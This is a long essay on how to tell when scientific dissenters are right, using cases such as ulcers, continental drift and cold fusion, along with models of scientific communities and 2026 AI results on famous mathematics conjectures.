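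Wegener's theory of continental drift showed at least two of Irving Langmuir's symptoms of pathological science. His figures for Greenland's movement were within the errors of the old observations, and many geologists found the theory fantastic. Infections often show Langmuir's first symptom, an effect whose size barely depends on the strength of its cause, because bacteria multiply and a small dose can make someone as ill as a large one.

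So one symptom on its own means little. But Bauer's examples differ from Langmuir's. More data makes a real signal in particle physics stand out more clearly from the background, and engineers can compare one atomic clock with another, whereas more data on N-rays never made them easier to see. The first two symptoms are useful if they mean that an effect stays faint despite serious attempts to make it clearer, the opposite of replication that gets stronger. The third and fourth are probably almost useless.

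### Training, standing and persecution

Training should help because a trained person knows which mistakes others have already made, but its value depends heavily on who is being compared. In the earlier illustration of 100 specialists and 10,000 outsiders, specialists would account for half of the expected successes but only about 1 per cent of the failures, so being a specialist would have a likelihood ratio of about 50. Among specialists, training can't separate those who were right from those who were wrong. Avery, who was right, was an expert on the bacteria he studied, but Duesberg, who was wrong, was an expert on viruses. Marshall was right while still a trainee.

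Academic standing similarly helps distinguish Fleischmann from the author of a letter about perpetual motion, but not from Marshall.

Being an outsider is an unreliable sign that a dissenter is right, though some people count it in a dissenter's favour because outsiders have no stake in the old theory. Marshall had begun training in gastroenterology only in 1981, and Thagard notes that microbiologists received his theory much better than gastroenterologists did, who already had a theory about acid. But Avery was right without being an outsider, and Pauling was wrong about cancer when he came to it as one. Outsiders lack a field's prejudices, but they also lack its experience. The most promising outsiders may be experts in a neighbouring field that has the right tools, as microbiologists were for ulcers.

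Persecution doesn't reliably distinguish dissenters who were right from those who were wrong. Lykoudis and Marshall were both right about ulcers, but the Greek authorities fined Lykoudis, while Marshall published in *The Lancet* within two years of growing the bacteria. American authorities burned Wilhelm Reich's books and jailed him in 1957 over boxes that he said collected a life energy called orgone, which doesn't exist. Dissenters also tend to exaggerate how badly their colleagues treat them. Hook points out that Duesberg kept his post at Berkeley and his seat in the National Academy of Sciences, and that his unorthodox theory of cancer received a respectful hearing.

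A dissenter's past success should be a good sign if judgement carries over from one question to another. Avery had a long record of good work, while Marshall had almost none. Pauling had one of the best records in chemistry, but Hook recalls that he proposed a three-stranded structure for DNA that contained elementary chemical errors.

Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, sociologists who studied fringe physics, observe that fringe authors value independence so highly that each tends to keep a separate theory. Mainstream physicists also value originality, but they build on each other's results and try to reach agreement. Working in isolation is a sensible sign that a dissenter is wrong, since people who never let colleagues correct them will keep their mistakes. However, Wegener did much of his work alone and was right about continental drift, and the chemists who mistakenly believed in polywater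 had all the habits of a normal scientific community.

### Sulloway's data on who backs new theories

In *Born to Rebel* (1996), the historian Frank Sulloway tried to identify what sort of person supports a scientific innovation. He collected data on the age, religion, social class and other characteristics of nearly 4,000 scientists who had taken sides across 28 controversies. His best-known result was that later-born children were about twice as likely as firstborns to support new theories. He suggested that firstborns identify with their parents and authority, while younger children have to find a different role in the family.

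Wegener was the youngest of five children, which fits the theory that later-born children are more likely to dissent, but Marshall was the eldest of four. Alfred Russel Wallace, the eighth of nine, was right about natural selection, but he also spent years campaigning for spiritualism and against smallpox vaccination, and was wrong about both.

Other researchers have disputed Sulloway's data and his explanation. He had to decide which historical figures to include and how to classify their opinions, and Frederic Townsend reported that he could not reproduce the results. Sulloway rejected the criticism. In 2015 Julia Rohrer and colleagues analysed more than 20,000 people in the United States, Britain and Germany and found no lasting effect of birth order on broad personality traits, apart from a very small one on how intelligent people thought they were. This makes Sulloway's explanation much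 less likely, though it doesn't directly refute his finding about historical scientists.

Even if Sulloway was right, he measured who supports new ideas, not whether those ideas are true. His later *Sources of Scientific Innovation* (2009) divides innovations into four types: radical ones such as Darwin's, technical ones such as Einstein's, controversial ones such as Semmelweis's, and conservative ones such as eugenics. Different kinds of people support each type. Later-borns also favoured phrenology, the false theory that the shape of the skull reveals character. A trait that leads people to support both Darwin and phrenology may predict quite well who will dissent without predicting who will turn out to be right.

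### Being right about another controversy

*The Correct Contrarian Cluster* proposes looking at what else a dissenter believes. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, suspects that some people hold unpopular views because they like disagreeing and others because they reason well. The second group should be right more often about other questions too.

To find them, he would ask 10,000 intellectuals for their opinions on a long list of controversies. He would judge respondents by a few questions whose answers he considers certain, mainly atheism (true), the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (true), and the possibility of beings physically identical to us but without consciousness (false). If people who got these right were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would think it worth a closer look, but he would not accept it on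 that basis. He knew of no survey like this, and he prefers to judge the arguments themselves where he can.

Readers raised several objections in the comments. One was that an anchor might be wrong. Physicists still disagree about many-worlds, and a reader who had studied the subject for years thought Yudkowsky had overlooked serious alternatives. Another objection was that publishing the anchors invites people to fake the right answers. *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* similarly argues that a subtle unpopular opinion can be a sign of intelligence, but becomes a weaker sign once other people can copy it.

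A third objection was that someone who looks like a dissenter may be conforming to a smaller group. Yudkowsky agreed that if nearly all unpopular views were held for this reason, there would be no general tendency to find. He also admitted that his three anchors have more in common with each other than with a subject like nutrition. Someone good at abstract argument may pass all three and still be bad at judging a clinical trial.

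A better anchor would be a surprising claim that people can check, such as one the readers discussed, that a vehicle powered only by the wind can travel directly downwind faster than the wind. One reader, an experienced sailor, argued at length against a related claim about boats, then tried to prove it impossible and found that it was possible. In 2010 a team in California built a land vehicle that went downwind at more than twice the speed of the wind.

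The historical cases give Yudkowsky's proposal little support. Wallace was right on one great controversy and wrong on others. So was the British astronomer Fred Hoyle, who correctly explained how stars make most of the chemical elements but never accepted the big bang. These two cases can't settle the question, because the proposal concerns averages. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines Yudkowsky's own record and lists predictions that its author considers overconfident. The list is deliberately selective, and the author later accepted that one example might have a more favourable reading, so it can't give a success rate.

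### Weak points in the consensus

Dissenters should do better against a consensus that researchers have hardly tested, but only the first of these three cases fits. Doctors wrongly believed that bacteria could not live in the stomach, mainly because it is acidic, and few had looked. The consensus that humans have 48 chromosomes was also wrong, even though several researchers had counted them under the microscope and got that number. Biologists had done little to test whether arsenic could replace phosphorus in living things when Wolfe-Simon's team claimed that it could, but the old view that it could not was right.

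A consensus is also less reliable when its supporters rely on the same theory. Many American geologists rejected continental drift because of the same model of the crust, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would have been. The acid theory of ulcers had more varied support, from drug trials in many hospitals, yet it was incomplete. In 1989 many physicists rejected cold fusion before testing it because they relied on the same theory of fusion. They were right, probably because so many earlier experiments supported that theory. The reliability of a consensus may therefore depend more on how many independent tests support it than on how many people reached it independently.

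Finally, whether supporters of a consensus have something to lose hardly helps to separate good dissent from bad, since almost every established claim in medicine has someone's income behind it. Drug companies earned a great deal from acid-reducing drugs that ulcer patients took for years, whereas a course of antibiotics is short. Yet geologists resisted the idea that continents move for far longer than doctors resisted antibiotics for ulcers, although nobody stood to lose much money if it was true. The manufacturer of AZT and thousands of AIDS researchers stood to lose if Duesberg was right, but he was wrong.

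The base rate may already reflect weak points in the consensus. For example, someone who starts from the failure rate of poorly tested medical treatments shouldn't raise the odds of failure again because the treatment was poorly tested.

### Ranking the signs

The best-supported sign that a dissenter is right is replication that gets stronger before specialists accept the claim. By a rough count, three of six vindicated claims had it, those of Marshall and Warren, Avery, and Tjio and Levan, who counted 46 chromosomes. The claims of Wegener, Lykoudis and Noddack did not. Of ten failed claims, perhaps only polywater had it, since chemists in several countries made the liquid and measured it with better instruments before they found the impurities. The other nine were N-rays, the Davis–Barnes effect, mitogenetic rays, the Allison effect, cold fusion, the arsenic bacterium, and the claims of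 Duesberg, Benveniste and Pauling.

likelihood ratio = (3 ÷ 6) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 5

Counting the Allison effect as well, because of the secret test, would halve the ratio to 2.5. The cases are also famous rather than randomly sampled, so the figures below are judgements. They apply to dissent by specialists who have published evidence.

| Sign | Likely ratio | Main reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
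| Other laboratories replicate the effect and it gets stronger | About 5 | Rare among the failures |
| People outside the team confirm a risky prediction | About 5 | Most false successes came from the claimant's own group |
| Separate lines of evidence agree on an amount | 3–5 | Hard to achieve by accident, but few cases |
| The programme is progressive | 2–3 | Overlaps with successful predictions |
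| The claim explains the evidence for the old view | About 2 | Worth little if the explanation is only bias |
| Few people have directly tested the consensus | About 2 | Supports the denial more than the rival claim |
| A new instrument or kind of data | 1–2 | Common in both groups |
| Supporters of the consensus depend on one another | 1–2 | Hard to judge from outside |
| A known mechanism | 1–2 | Theorists can supply one for a false effect |
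| Training, standing or past success | About 1 | Useful mainly for telling specialists from outsiders |
| Outsider status, birth order, or opponents with something to lose | About 1 | No clear difference |
| Ridicule or persecution | 1 or less | Bad ideas attract it too |

The top three signs overlap. For example, the trials that cleared *H. pylori* from ulcer patients replicated Marshall's results and also confirmed his prediction that ulcers would stop coming back. If the signs were independent, they would have a combined likelihood ratio between 75 and 125, enough to bring a claim with a 1 per cent chance of being right to roughly even odds. If the overlap reduced the combined ratio to 20, the same claim would reach only about 17 per cent.

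## Whether the signs could have been read in advance

The people who proposed these signs already knew which dissenters had been right. The ratio of 5 for replication also comes from sixteen famous cases, including several that the sign was based on. A fairer test is to pick past dates and score each claim on what people knew then.

### Hindsight and overfitting

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one in three chance, while those who had learned that the British won put it above one in two. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can find bias in news stories, lists citing the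 early warnings and ignoring the uncertainty of the time as a common symptom. Many accounts of Wegener do this when they describe his fossils but leave out his figures for Greenland.

Overfitting is a separate problem. A rule overfits when it matches accidents of the cases used to make it, and this happens easily when there are few cases. Replication that gets stronger appeared in 4 of the 16 cases: 3 of the 6 vindicated claims and 1 of the 10 failed ones. Suppose a worthless sign also turns up in a quarter of all cases, whatever their outcome. The chance that it appears in at least 3 of the 6 and at most 1 of the 10 is:

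0.17 × 0.24 ≈ 0.04

That is low for a single sign, but people have proposed about a dozen. If all twelve were worthless and independent, the chance that at least one of them did this well would be:

1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 0.39

The margin of error on the ratio of 5 also runs from about 0.7 to nearly 40, so the count is weak evidence that replication is a useful sign. The better reason to trust replication is that real effects usually get easier to see as instruments improve.

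Physicists sometimes make the same mistake with even fewer cases. *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History* (2012) describes the usual argument, which is that a modern theory should have some quality because that quality helped an earlier theory succeed. For example, the anthropic principle explains features of the universe by the fact that we are here to observe them, but it doesn't give precise predictions. People excuse this by pointing to successful theories that also predicted little, though failed theories that predicted little are just as easy to find.

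*Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) argues that fitting a rule after the fact can work well when researchers have a lot of data, as long as someone tests the rule on data collected later. People who study dissent have few cases and have hardly ever tested their signs on new ones.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) sets out a stricter procedure for judging research questions. A person or program writes the questions using only papers published before a cutoff date, and nobody may change the wording after looking at later papers. Otherwise, Mao warns, the questions drift towards what the evaluator knows has happened. In a small trial in astronomy, later researchers took up all ten questions from one system, but in a larger round they also took up 73 per cent of questions made by filling in templates at random. Mao calculated that it would take about 209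 questions from each system to confirm the first system's apparent advantage. If 1 in 100 dissenting claims is right, someone would have to follow about 20,000 to collect 200 successes.

### Scoring the claims at different dates

The table scores four claims on the five signs that ranked highest. For each sign, a claim gets 1 point if the evidence available at the time showed it, 0 if nobody had tested it or the evidence was mixed, and −1 if someone had tested it and it had failed. These scores are judgements, and knowing the outcomes may well have influenced them.

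| Claim and date | Replication | Outside prediction | Amounts agree | Progress | Explains old evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 1915 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift, 1930 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift, end of 1966 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ulcers, 1983 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ulcers, 1984 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ulcers, 1994 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cold fusion, April 1989 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
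| Cold fusion, December 1989 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| HIV denial, 1987 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HIV denial, 1996 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

In 1915 Wegener could explain the shared fossils but not the success of the American model of the crust, so drift scores 0 for explaining the old evidence. By 1930 du Toit's fieldwork had strengthened the case, but Jeffreys had shown that Wegener's forces were far too weak. Other geologists were applying the theory to new problems. History of Geology Newsletter notes that the Swiss geologist Émile Argand used it to explain mountains as the result of collisions between continents. His explanation was not yet a confirmed prediction.

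Marshall and Warren's theory started no better. In their 1983 letters to *The Lancet*, which Thagard quotes, Marshall himself asked whether the bacteria caused disease or just lived in stomachs that were already damaged. Other researchers could also reasonably suspect contamination. The point for 1984 is generous, because groups abroad had confirmed that the bacteria were linked to gastritis but not that they caused ulcers.

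Cold fusion loses a point in April 1989 because Fleischmann and Pons had reported far too few neutrons for the heat. Other laboratories were announcing both successes and failures that month. By December most had found nothing, and supporters were blaming bad palladium. Duesberg's claim that HIV does not cause AIDS gets 0 in 1987 because nobody had yet tested it properly. By 1996 studies of drug users in Vancouver and of British haemophiliacs had contradicted it. Deaths fell after doctors began combining HIV drugs, but mostly after 1996, so the decline doesn't count here.

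The early scores all lie between −1 and 1, and changing a single entry could make a failed claim score as high as a vindicated one, or higher. The late scores are far apart. But the choice of dates exaggerates how well the signs work, because 1966 and 1994 were the years when the decisive evidence came in or specialists acted on it. On a date picked at random between 1912 and 1966, continental drift would probably have scored close to 0.

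Thagard found a similar change in a computer simulation of how well beliefs about ulcers fit together. The simulation rejected the bacterial theory when given the beliefs of a typical gastroenterologist in 1983, and accepted it when given those of 1995. Marshall and Warren had good reason to disagree with their colleagues in 1983, since they had seen the bacteria too often to blame contamination, but an outsider would have had to take their word for it.

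### Whether an outsider could have known first

By about 1990, a careful outsider could have known from the first few eradication trials that bacteria cause ulcers. Many researchers who worked on the bacterium were already convinced by then, but the American panel did not recommend antibiotics until four years later. An outsider who understood the *Eltanin* profile at the end of 1966 would have been a year or so ahead of most geologists on continental drift.

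An outsider using the table would have been slower than the specialists to reject cold fusion. Many physicists rejected the claim within weeks because the expected neutrons were missing, while a score of −1 would have been a reason to wait. Outsiders can generally judge a claim sooner than only the slower specialists, because they depend on results that specialists must first produce and publish.

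People judging a disputed theory can also misread the results of its tests. In 1934 a newspaper article, *WEGENER THEORY*, reported that a Norwegian expedition had remeasured Greenland's longitude using radio time signals. The writer thought the new figures proved "indubitably" that Greenland was moving west. Someone assessing continental drift that week would have counted this as a confirmed prediction. The theory was right, but the reported movement was a measurement error, because Greenland had moved only a metre or two since 1870, too little for the expedition to detect.

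A second scorer might also fill in the table quite differently. Mao had two people independently label what had become of 90 research questions, and both had the later papers to consult. Their agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Hindsight can affect AI systems too. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told three language models to ignore everything after a given date. On questions about cause and effect, the models answered as they should have without later knowledge in only 39 to 62 per cent of cases, rising to 59 to 71 per cent with better instructions. Newer models may do better. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests a more promising approach, training a model only on old texts. Such a model could judge Wegener's 1912 lecture without knowing what followed if no later text was included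 in its training data, but the tests can't rule that out.

### Signs that overlap

Each sign counts as separate evidence in the table's totals, but the signs often rest on the same evidence. The ulcer trials alone account for at least three of the four points in 1994.

Suppose that among 100 right claims 50 have been replicated, and among 100 wrong claims 10 have. Suppose the same numbers hold for outside predictions. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 5. How much they are worth together depends on how often they occur in the same claims:

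| How the signs overlap | Right claims with both | Wrong claims with both | Combined ratio | Chance of being right, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 1 | 25 | 20% |
| Partly overlapping | 40 | 4 | 10 | 9% |
| Heavily overlapping | 40 | 8 | 5 | 5% |

In the last row, replicated claims are equally likely to have a confirmed prediction whether they are right (40 out of 50) or wrong (8 out of 10). The confirmed prediction therefore adds no information, and anyone who multiplies 5 by 5 will overestimate a claim's probability about fourfold.

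Replications may not be independent of each other. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* surveys cases in which physicists' beliefs biased their observations and calculations towards what they expected. Three positive results are weaker evidence if all three laboratories expected the effect than if they had doubted it.

### Newton in 1900 and Einstein in 1915

A recent attempt to turn one sign into a formula has the same problem. Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, propose that physicists should judge a new theory, before looking at new data, by how many well-tested rules it breaks. If it breaks *C* rules without a good independent reason, its weight is:

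weight = e^(−*C*)

Each broken rule multiplies the theory's weight by about 0.37. They tried this on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, using the rules that physicists accepted in 1900. It breaks four of them: absolute time, the old rule for comparing moving observers (Galilean invariance), flat space, and gravity that acts instantly at any distance. Its weight is therefore e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so the formula strongly favours Newton's theory.

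By 1915 physicists had good evidence for special relativity, under which nothing travels faster than light. Newton's gravity breaks at least two of the new rules, while general relativity breaks none, so the formula now gives odds of e², or about 7 to 1, in favour of Einstein. Because it gives opposite answers for the same two theories 15 years apart, Jimenez and colleagues sensibly conclude that anyone using it must write down the date and the rules.

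The calculation multiplies the penalties as if the broken rules were independent. But absolute time, Galilean invariance and instantaneous gravity all have to be given up once the speed of light is a limit that every observer agrees on. Counting those three as one change leaves two broken rules, and the weight in 1900 rises from 0.018 to e⁻², about 0.14. The odds for Einstein in 1915 shrink in the same way, from 7:1 to about 2.7:1.

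Jimenez and colleagues admit that hindsight may have affected their tests. They try to prevent this by using only rules that physicists had confirmed before each dispute. Their hardest case is Lee and Yang's 1956 proposal that the weak force treats left and right differently. The proposal was right, but the formula counts against it if left–right symmetry is on the list of rules. They argue that the symmetry should not be on the list because nobody had tested it for the weak force. That is true, but hardly anyone would have thought to leave it out before Lee and Yang pointed out that it was untested.

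### Acceptance and pursuit

If the signs reveal so little early on, scientists need another way to decide how to treat a new dissenting claim. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the largest number of important problems so far and left the fewest unsolved, but that they can reasonably pursue a rival that has solved fewer in total if it has lately been solving them faster.

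Laudan's rule explains how sceptics could behave well in the ulcer case. Thagard describes gastroenterologists who doubted Marshall and Warren but were curious enough to start their own studies. The rule is less useful for a new claim, which has no rate of progress yet, so it would have given geologists little help with Wegener's lecture in 1912.

A claim can also deserve pursuit when the evidence seems to be against it. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) recounts an argument that this was true of the bacterial theory in the 1950s, even after Palmer had failed to find bacteria in his stomach samples. Two researchers had pointed out in 1940 that a silver stain was important for seeing these bacteria. Palmer cited their paper but used a different stain. Someone who noticed this in 1954 would have had good reason to repeat the study with silver,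 though still no good reason to believe that bacteria cause ulcers.

### Zollman's model

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer model to study what happens when a community gives up on an idea too soon. In his 2007 version, a few scientists choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works 50 per cent of the time. Treatment B works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9. Each round has three steps:

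1. Each scientist gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment she thinks is better.
2. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
3. She updates her beliefs with Bayes' rule.

If everyone comes to prefer A, nobody collects more data on B, and the community stays wrong permanently. This can easily happen, because B is only slightly better. A batch of 1,000 patients on B will produce fewer than 500 successes about 46 per cent of the time. When everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop B. When each scientist sees only two neighbours' results, a few usually keep using B long enough to show that it is better. The community then learns more slowly but is more often right.

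In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that stubborn scientists can protect B too. But when the scientists were both very stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. So it helps to keep a minority view alive for a while, but not indefinitely.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the 2007 model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. They found that limiting communication helps only when there are few scientists, small batches of data and two treatments that are nearly equal. With ten scientists and 1,000 patients each, the benefit was under 2 percentage points when treatment B worked 51 per cent of the time, and at 52.5 per cent or more it was zero. With 100 scientists, and B back at 50.1 per cent, the fully connected community got the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time,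 in an average of 20 rounds. The community in which each scientist saw two neighbours' results was always right but needed 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long for an improvement of less than 1 percentage point.

Rosenstock and colleagues still accept that a temporary variety of views helps in all the models they discuss. But they think there are better ways to get it than hiding data, such as having some scientists keep testing the less promising theory, or requiring more evidence before anyone drops it. However, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that produce this variety can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

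Later research also weakens Zollman's main historical example. He suggested that doctors abandoned the bacterial theory of ulcers because too many of them heard about Palmer's 1954 study. Radomski and colleagues searched English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from roughly the decade before that study. Words containing "acid" appeared about 14.6 times per article, and words containing "bacter" about 0.4 times. Researchers had apparently lost interest in bacteria long before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another case in which too much communication led scientists to abandon a good theory.

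A newer model suggests that it is essential for scientists to tell each other which theory they support. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated scientists who each considered two theories of burning, phlogiston and oxygen. When the evidence turned against phlogiston, they became uncertain for a time and then switched. Simulated scientists with only one theory just adjusted their estimates. In another run, half the scientists saw only how much gas a burning substance takes up, and half saw only how its weight changes. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group went on favouring phlogiston. When they also shared which theory they supported, both groups chose oxygen. The model makes it fairly easy to choose correctly, because there are only two theories, one of them is right, and everyone considers both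 from the start.

### When a test is worth its cost

None of these models requires the minority view to be probably true. Roughly, a test is worth running if:

chance the claim is right × chance the test would show it × benefit > cost of the test

Suppose a specialist's claim has a 2 per cent chance of being right, a trial would detect the effect half the time, and the discovery would be worth $1 billion. The trial is then worth up to $10 million (0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion), even though the claim is probably false. For an outsider's claim with the same potential benefit but a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, a trial is worth only about $5,000. Both figures are probably too high, because they leave out the harm from a false positive and dissenters tend to exaggerate the benefit.

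A doctor in 1984 who gave Marshall's theory a 5 per cent chance should have gone on prescribing acid-reducing drugs, but she could also sensibly have asked some of her patients to join a trial of antibiotics.

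## AI results that contradicted expert expectation

A computer can check some mathematical claims in seconds, whereas a trial of an ulcer treatment takes years. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and some of the answers were not what most specialists expected. These results did not overturn a consensus in the way Wegener and Marshall did, because the specialists were wrong about conjectures they knew were unproven.

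### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly 1 unit apart. Points spaced 1 unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2*n*. Reducing the grid spacing to 1/5 raises this to nearly 6*n*, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so most points have 12 others exactly 1 unit away. With well-chosen spacings, the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

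Many mathematicians believed that Erdős had found the best kind of arrangement, according to Ngo (2026) in *OpenAI chatbot solves 80-year-old math problem, drawing praise from experts*. It is less clear how firmly they believed it. Many papers on the problem had brought little improvement (Computational Complexity, 2026), so they probably believed it largely because nobody had found anything better.

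OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs. OpenAI researchers Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke verified the proof. Outside mathematicians also examined it and wrote a companion paper at OpenAI's request. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) describes the result as correct.

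The model applied known mathematical tools where nobody seems to have tried them. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts OpenAI consulted said a proof that Erdős was right would have been far richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new ideas that also work elsewhere. If so, mathematicians had less reason to look for counterexamples, and their failure to find one in 80 years was weaker evidence that he was right than it seemed.

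### The Jacobian conjecture

Suppose a set of polynomial formulas maps each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or shrink volume near each point. If it is never zero, the formulas can be undone near any given point. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomials undoes the formulas everywhere at once. The one-variable case is easy to prove, since a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

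On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. The mathematician John Baez (2026) gives the formulas:

F(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*y*²(3*xy* + 4)(*xy* + 1) + *z*(*xy* + 1)³, 3*xy*²(3*xy* + 4) + 3*xz*(*xy* + 1)² + *y*, 2*x* − *x*³*z* − 3*x*²*y*)

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but F maps the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0).

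F has no inverse, because it sends all three points to the same point. You can check this by hand. For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirms the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Adding variables that the formulas leave unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but does not settle the two-variable case.

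The mathematician Terence Tao calls the Jacobian conjecture "notorious" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He notes that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. There is little documentation of how many specialists had believed the conjecture. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude about this, and it replied that the problem was still open with no known counterexample, which was a couple of days out of date.

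### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) in the obvious way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 later researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that many researchers expected the true value to be exactly 2.

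Experts who expected matrix multiplication to have an exponent of 2 had little evidence for it. The known lower bounds allowed 2, but they allowed 2.3 just as well. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions on the question to "a sense of how the world should be".

OpenAI's first result on the problem, published in October 2026, seemed to support the usual view. It was a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, apparently another step towards 2. Rafael Pass and several other researchers soon proved the same bound in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the argument for other specialists. Then on 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*^2.25 is ten times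 *n*².

OpenAI wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checked version leaves out division, which the paper allows. Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent for ordinary numbers, so this omission hardly matters. Maier suggests that the result would explain why earlier methods stalled near 2.37, but it can do so only partly, since those methods still had room to improve to 2.25.

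### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Companies can use linear programming to find the cheapest delivery schedule that meets every customer's order. The possible schedules form a solid with flat sides in many dimensions, and the best one is at a corner. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, looks for it by moving along the edges from corner to corner. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether any corner can always be reached from any other in at most as many moves as the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. In a cube, which has six sides and three dimensions, three moves are always enough.

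Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it needed only about 5 per cent more moves than Hirsch's limit. Researchers then concentrated on a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in which the limit can be any fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no polynomial is large enough.

This result was less surprising than the one on matrices. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that the online collaboration he ran on the problem in 2010 tried both to prove and to disprove it. That same day, OpenAI also showed that the sunflower conjecture, the subject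 of his second collaboration, is true. That conjecture is about patterns that must appear in large collections of sets.

Huiberts had not read the Hirsch proof when she wrote about it. She believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate, a version of the proof that a computer can check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year agreed with what specialists expected. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had computed more than ten trillion of them, and all of them were on the line. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

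Six weeks earlier, an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, which rules out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they could lie. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that "no one ever imagined" anyone would prove this without also proving the full hypothesis. Specialists were right about where the zeros lie, but they had not expected the weaker statement to be proved first.

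### OpenAI's October release

The weaker statement was part of a much larger release, which comes closer to giving a rate because it includes many problems that never made the news. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts cover about 9 per cent of them. According to OpenAI's own breakdown, cited by Leech and colleagues, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent.

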